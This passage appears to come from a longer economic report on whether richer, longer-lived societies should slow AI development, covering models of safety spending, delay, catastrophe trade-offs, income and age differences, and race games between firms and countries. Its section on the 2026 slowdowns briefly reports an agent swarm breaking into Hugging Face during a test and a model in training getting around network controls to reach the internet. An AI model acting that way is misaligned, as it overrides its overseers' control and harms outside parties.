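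Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly argue, in an April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety and that current efforts are inadequate given the danger. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't name the right amount to spend, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### When money can't replace time

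Jones took the arrival of AI as given, so his results can't show that spending on safety is better than slowing down. Spending can substitute for delay only if it can remove enough of the danger before AI is launched.

Suppose AI starts with a 20% risk and safety spending can remove at most half of it, so that at least 10% always remains. People with γ = 2 would accept a risk of at most 4.9% for an AI that brings fast growth but no medical benefit, so they should refuse to launch it however much they have spent on safety. If the AI would also halve the death rate, they would accept a risk of up to 29%. The launch would then be acceptable even at the original 20%, and safety spending would reduce the risk further.

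Extra time also helps people who are spending on safety. In Jones's table, people with twenty years to prepare spend a smaller share of GDP each year than people with five, and they end up safer. In his formula, people with less time can make up for it by spending faster. That may not be possible in real research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Gan roughly estimates how long the safety work would take, using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In this scenario, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of losing control on the way. A regulator wants to keep the risk close to 1% a month, so safety researchers would have to halve the final system's risk almost six times. Each halving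 takes 2.9 months even if the developer puts all its computing power into safety, for a total of at least 17 months.

The regulator in this scenario will accept only a year's delay because it fears that a rival will catch up. Gan proposes working on safety first and then developing the AI at the usual speed. Because computing power keeps growing, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to follow the original schedule, so it can use more of them for safety research. This plan lowers the risk from 75% to 8% even if safety research is much less productive than assumed, and costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is far less productive than that, no plan can meet the limits on both danger and delay. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

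Competition can also keep extra money from improving safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that choose between speed and safety. When the number of firms passes a certain point, they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but whether it makes the AI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that point. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter made a similar objection to Aschenbrenner, arguing that governments that fear conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich their citizens are.

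### Waiting to learn what the danger is

Delay can be worthwhile even if nobody is working on safety and life isn't becoming more valuable. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might turn out to be harmful, with society learning about the harm over time. They find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

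Waiting can be better because people can adopt a technology later but may be unable to undo its harm. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of being safe and is worth 100 if it is, but does damage worth 600 if it isn't. Adopting it now is worth 30 on average, which is better than never adopting it. But if people will learn in five years whether it is safe, they can wait and adopt it only if it is. At a discount rate of 3%, waiting is worth 77. If people could instead switch off a harmful AI after five years and stop all further damage, adopting it at once would be worth about 82, which is better than waiting.

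Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption. If the damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology could do more harm before anyone understands it. They think this is plausible for AI, because experts fear both misuse and existential risks, and more capable systems would make both worse. Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly, since they don't bear all the harm they cause. For example, a social media platform might profit from disinformation that damages democracy.

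The argument assumes that people can learn while they wait. If they can learn about the dangers of AI only by using it, they learn nothing under a complete ban and more from limited use where mistakes are reversible. When nobody knows how such learning works, the most reliable policy is a speed limit that adapts to the evidence, according to 2026 work by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo that Gan cites.

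### More than one catastrophe

AI is only one of the dangers that a rich society could pay to reduce. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging each danger separately can lead to bad decisions, because preventing all of them may not be worth the total cost even if preventing each one would be worth its own.

Suppose there are two dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and preventing either costs a third of all consumption for good. With γ = 2 and today's consumption, these are the illustrative results:

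| What society prevents | Consumption | Chance of survival | Expected wellbeing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither danger | 1 | 81% | 4.86 |
| One danger | 0.67 | 90% | 4.95 |
| Both dangers | 0.44 | 100% | 4.75 |

Either programme passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but doing both is worse than doing nothing. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so giving up another third of their consumption hurts them more. If each programme cost less than about 29% of consumption, people should pay for both. Preventing one danger would then make preventing the other more valuable, as with heart disease and cancer.

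Martin and Pindyck considered seven threats, including viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* explains that the best set to prevent depends in a complicated way on people's patience and risk aversion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this approach treats catastrophes as equivalent to losing a fixed share of consumption, so getting richer doesn't make people willing to spend a larger share on prevention. It does when a catastrophe means death and γ is above 1, and a rich society may then be able to afford all the programmes that a poor one has to choose between.

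For AI, this means that people can't spend the large sums in Jones's paper on every threat. It also changes the value of speed. An AI that ended several other dangers at once would be worth more than the sum of its separate benefits, because people would no longer have to pay for several programmes. Making biological weapons easier to build would reduce an AI's value.

### Slower, redirected or faster

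A longer life changes this choice immediately, while higher income changes it gradually. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, once people are giving up consumption for safety, doubling the value they place on the future would lower the hazard they tolerate by about 43%. Life extension could have roughly that effect on people who count only their own future, with ρ at 1% and the ordinary death rate falling from 1% almost to zero. A tenfold advance in technology would lower the hazard by only about 37%, because more advanced technology also brings new dangers. (Both figures are illustrations.)

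A rising value of life supports slower AI development when moving faster makes each advance more dangerous, when safety research or evidence takes time that money can't shorten, or when the risk left after all useful spending is still above the cutoff. It supports moving money and researchers into safety, without a general slowdown, when they can remove most of the danger before launch and competition doesn't lead developers to use the extra resources to go faster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that even a few years of protective technologies advancing ahead of dangerous ones could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

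The conditions for faster growth are stricter. Existing dangers must be large compared with those of the next advances, γ must be above 1, governments must turn greater wealth into greater safety, and the growth must be broad. Making the whole economy richer before powerful AI arrives could meet these conditions, but speeding up AI ahead of everything else would give people less time to become rich and cautious before the most dangerous launches.

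## Would a richer, longer-lived society actually choose more caution?

Many people in a richer, longer-lived society would want more caution, but the society might not choose it. In the models, a planner decides for everyone. In reality, people disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and the companies and governments that decide keep much of the gain while everyone shares the danger.

### Who should want to hurry

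Jones points out that people with different incomes should feel very differently about AI. The value of a year of life, v(c), rises with consumption when γ is 1 or more, so poorer people should be readier to gamble for a higher standard of living. With γ = 2, someone who consumes $10,000 a year should accept a 31% risk of extinction for a permanent 50% rise in consumption, compared with 5.3% for someone at the American average of $40,000. (Both figures are illustrations.)

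People with the same income may also differ in risk aversion, γ. For somebody who consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption if γ is 2, about 26 if γ is 3 and about 100 if γ is 5.

Bostrom expects a similar split by age and health. People who are old or ill may die before a safer AI arrives, while healthy young people have time to wait for one. The illustrative table below combines both kinds of difference and shows the launch risk at which each person should stop waiting. The calculations use a γ of 2, a ρ of 3%, a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, and a successful AI that brings unlimited consumption and a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

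| Years of life left without the AI | Consumes $10,000 a year | Consumes $40,000 | Consumes $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 62% | 61% |
| 20 | 37% | 30% | 28% |
| 40 | 27% | 19% | 16% |
| 60 | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| 1,400 | 13% | 3.4% | 0.3% |

With ordinary lifespans, the number of years people have left affects their preferred launch date much more than their income does. People in the bottom row have no more longevity to gain, so their decision depends on how much they want to be richer. The poorest person in the table would launch about five years before the richest if both have 40 years left, and about 37 years before if both have 1,400 years left. Life extension for everyone would therefore end most of the disagreement between old and young, but it would increase the disagreement between rich and poor.

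Poverty and short lives tend to go together. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it. People there should prefer an earlier launch, both because they are poorer and because they have fewer years left. A planner who gave extra weight to the worst off would also launch earlier than one who counted everyone equally.

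The prediction about income is less certain than the one about age. Most studies that compare richer and poorer people in the same country find that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises more slowly than income. If the elasticity is 0.55, someone with twice the average consumption values a year of life at 4.4 years of their own consumption, compared with 8.2 for someone with half the average. The richer person should then accept a larger risk of death for the same percentage gain in consumption.

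AI might not give everyone the same percentage gain, either, and poor people have more reason to accept its risks only if they expect to share in the gains. Suppose AI would triple consumption for a shareholder who consumes $80,000 a year but raise it only 10% for a worker who consumes $20,000. Even with γ = 2, the shareholder should accept a risk of up to 4.9% and the worker only 3.5%.

### When only some people get longer lives

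If life extension reaches only part of the population, the people it reaches gain a reason to wait, while everyone else still has a reason to hurry. Suppose half the population has 1,400 years left and the other half has 40. A launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 10% a year. A successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years and make life twice as good, and nobody discounts the future.

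As in the earlier timing examples, the untreated half would do best with a launch after 9.3 years, and the treated half would do best with a launch after 49.5 years. A planner who counted both halves equally would launch after about 17 years. The illustrative table below shows each group's chance of living to see a successful launch.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance for people with 40 years left | Chance for people with 1,400 years left |
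|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 years | 20% | 64% | 80% |
| 17 years | 9% | 59% | 90% |
| 49.5 years | 0.35% | 29% | 96% |

The longest wait would be a disaster for the untreated, most of whom would die during it. The compromise is much easier to accept, because compared with the early launch, the untreated lose five percentage points and the treated gain ten.

Giving everyone the treatment would end the conflict, because the whole population would then prefer to wait. A believable promise of the treatment could have nearly the same effect. In the same example, people with 40 years left should wait for a cure if they are certain to get it within about 17 years. A government that wanted more time for safety research could therefore win support for a delay by widening access to medicine.

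A promise of this kind can't help people who will die before the cure arrives. Bostrom considers how much weight a planner should give them if the worst off have priority. He first asks how to tell who is worst off. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think that having lived fewer years is enough to give the 10-year-old the stronger claim. He finds it more plausible to compare how long their whole lives will be, which makes their claims equal, or perhaps how many years they have left, which favours the 20-year-old.

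By either of those measures, someone of 80 who will just miss a cure for ageing is far worse off than someone of 40 who will get it and live for centuries. Although the prospect of a cure gives most people a reason to wait, Bostrom concludes that a planner who gives priority to the worst off would put more weight on those who will miss it, and so would favour an earlier launch.

### When the gain is private and the danger is shared

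Developers would die in an extinction too, so they have some reason to be careful. But a company that considers only its own people leaves out almost all of the harm. If an AI company has 10,000 owners and employees, each with a VSL of $10 million, they should together be willing to pay $100 million to avoid a launch that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. At the same VSL, the country's roughly 340 million people should be willing to pay $3.4 trillion to avoid it.

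Now suppose a delay would remove the added risk but cost the company 1% of its value. NDTV Profit's *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. For a company of that size, 1% is $15 billion. The delay would be worth more than 200 times that much to Americans as a whole, but the company's own people would choose it for their own sake only if they valued their lives at $1.5 billion each.

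Whether growing rich could make them that cautious depends on γ. If γ is 2, someone who consumes about $470,000 a year has a VSL of roughly $1.5 billion, so a company of such people would choose the delay without any regulation. If the VSL rises only in proportion to income, their VSL is less than $120 million, and they would launch without the delay.

Countries face a similar problem. Imagine two countries where people consume today's average and γ is 2. Each can launch an AI that doubles its own consumption but carries a 5% risk of killing everyone in both. These are the illustrative payoffs in expected wellbeing per year:

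| | The other country holds back | The other country launches |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6.00 | 5.70 |
| Launch | 6.18 | 5.87 |

Each country does better by launching, whatever the other does, but if both launch, both end up worse off than if neither had. Although people in both countries value a year of life at six years of consumption, they still run a risk they would refuse if they decided together. Longer lives alone wouldn't change this, because extra years multiply every figure in the table by the same factor.

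Greater wealth could change the game. If people in both countries are ten times richer, launching alone lowers a country's wellbeing from 6.90 to 6.60, so neither wants to start. But each may still fear what a rival would do with a lead. Suppose a country left behind loses a fifth of its wellbeing through lost security or independence:

| Ten times richer | The other country holds back | The other country launches |
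|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6.90 | 5.24 |
| Launch | 6.60 | 6.27 |

Each country now wants to make the same choice as the other, whether that is to hold back or launch. A high value of life makes an agreement to hold back easier to keep because neither side gains by breaking it, but each must be confident that the other is keeping it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes several measures that could provide such confidence. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and he welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

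Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI isn't fixed but depends on how carefully developers work, so a careful company can make the whole industry safer by showing that good practices are possible. This gives a cautious person a reason to join the race. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too, which does more harm than good if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. Amodei's argument also fails to restrain anyone if every developer believes it is the careful one.

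### How people treat ordinary risks

Evidence from jobs, surveys and hospitals gives these predictions mixed support. In Aldy and Viscusi's wage data, the VSL falls late in working life, as Bostrom's account would predict, but it is also low among the youngest workers, who have the most years to lose. The surveys that Krupnick reviewed are inconclusive.

Very old people may also be less willing to gamble than Bostrom's model implies. Most of the hospital patients in the study he cites would give up no more than a month of their next year for excellent health. If they treated a risk of death like a loss of time, they would accept at most about an 8% risk of immediate death for a year of excellent health. They might accept a far higher risk for extra decades of life, but the researchers didn't ask them about that.

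All of these studies concern risks or losses that fall on one person, so they are weak evidence of how people would vote on a risk to everyone when the reward might be centuries of life.

Asking people whether AI is moving too fast wouldn't answer this question, because their answers depend on both what they want and what they believe. In the first table above, someone with average consumption should launch at a risk of up to 30% if they have 20 years left, and up to 14% if they have 60. If the older person thinks the risk is 40% and the younger one thinks it is 5%, only the older person will want to wait, despite being willing to accept more risk. Bostrom adds that people may answer out of concern for a grandchild or future generations, from a wish for glory or profit, or because they misjudge their own interests. Some may say what they think sounds respectable.

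A better survey would tell everyone the same odds and the same reward, then compare the answers by age, income and health. It would also vary the number of extra years of life offered, and ask separately about a risk to oneself and a risk to everyone. The most useful way to study how longer life affects behaviour is to compare people of the same age when the life expectancy of some has suddenly changed, for instance because a fatal disease has become treatable. If the theory is right, those who now expect to live longer should take fewer risks of lasting harm and save more, provided that their income continues through the extra years.

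### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies slowed down in 2026, but mostly after their systems had misbehaved. In July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources into safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

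Amodei (2026) called for a wider slowdown that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable swarm might do.

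President Trump refused, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest with China. This is the fear of being left behind in the second game above, and a country can act on it no matter how highly its citizens value their lives. In November, Trump warned that blocking new data centres would drive AI companies abroad.

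On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the decision was not a response to any incident, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. He called a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

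The delay may have cost Anthropic less than that suggests. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the rise as a rebound from a slide the week before, so it isn't clear what investors thought of the delay.

None of this is a general halt. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons but released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

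These events don't test whether people become more cautious as they grow richer or live longer, because neither incomes nor lifespans changed much between July and November. The evidence about how AI systems behave did change, and people at any income should respond to a higher estimate of δ. Even Anthropic's delay came two months after Amodei had cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down.

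The models do show who would lose from a slowdown like the one Amodei wants. Suppose it delayed a launch by two years, and launching now carried a 20% risk. Counting only the chance of living through a successful launch, the delay helps someone with 40 years left if it cuts the risk below about 16%. For someone with 1,400 years left, a cut to just under 19.9% is enough. Someone with five years left has a 33% chance of dying during the delay, so they would be worse off even if it made the launch perfectly safe. They would lose less if existing AI kept improving medicine in the meantime. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects progress to remain fast.
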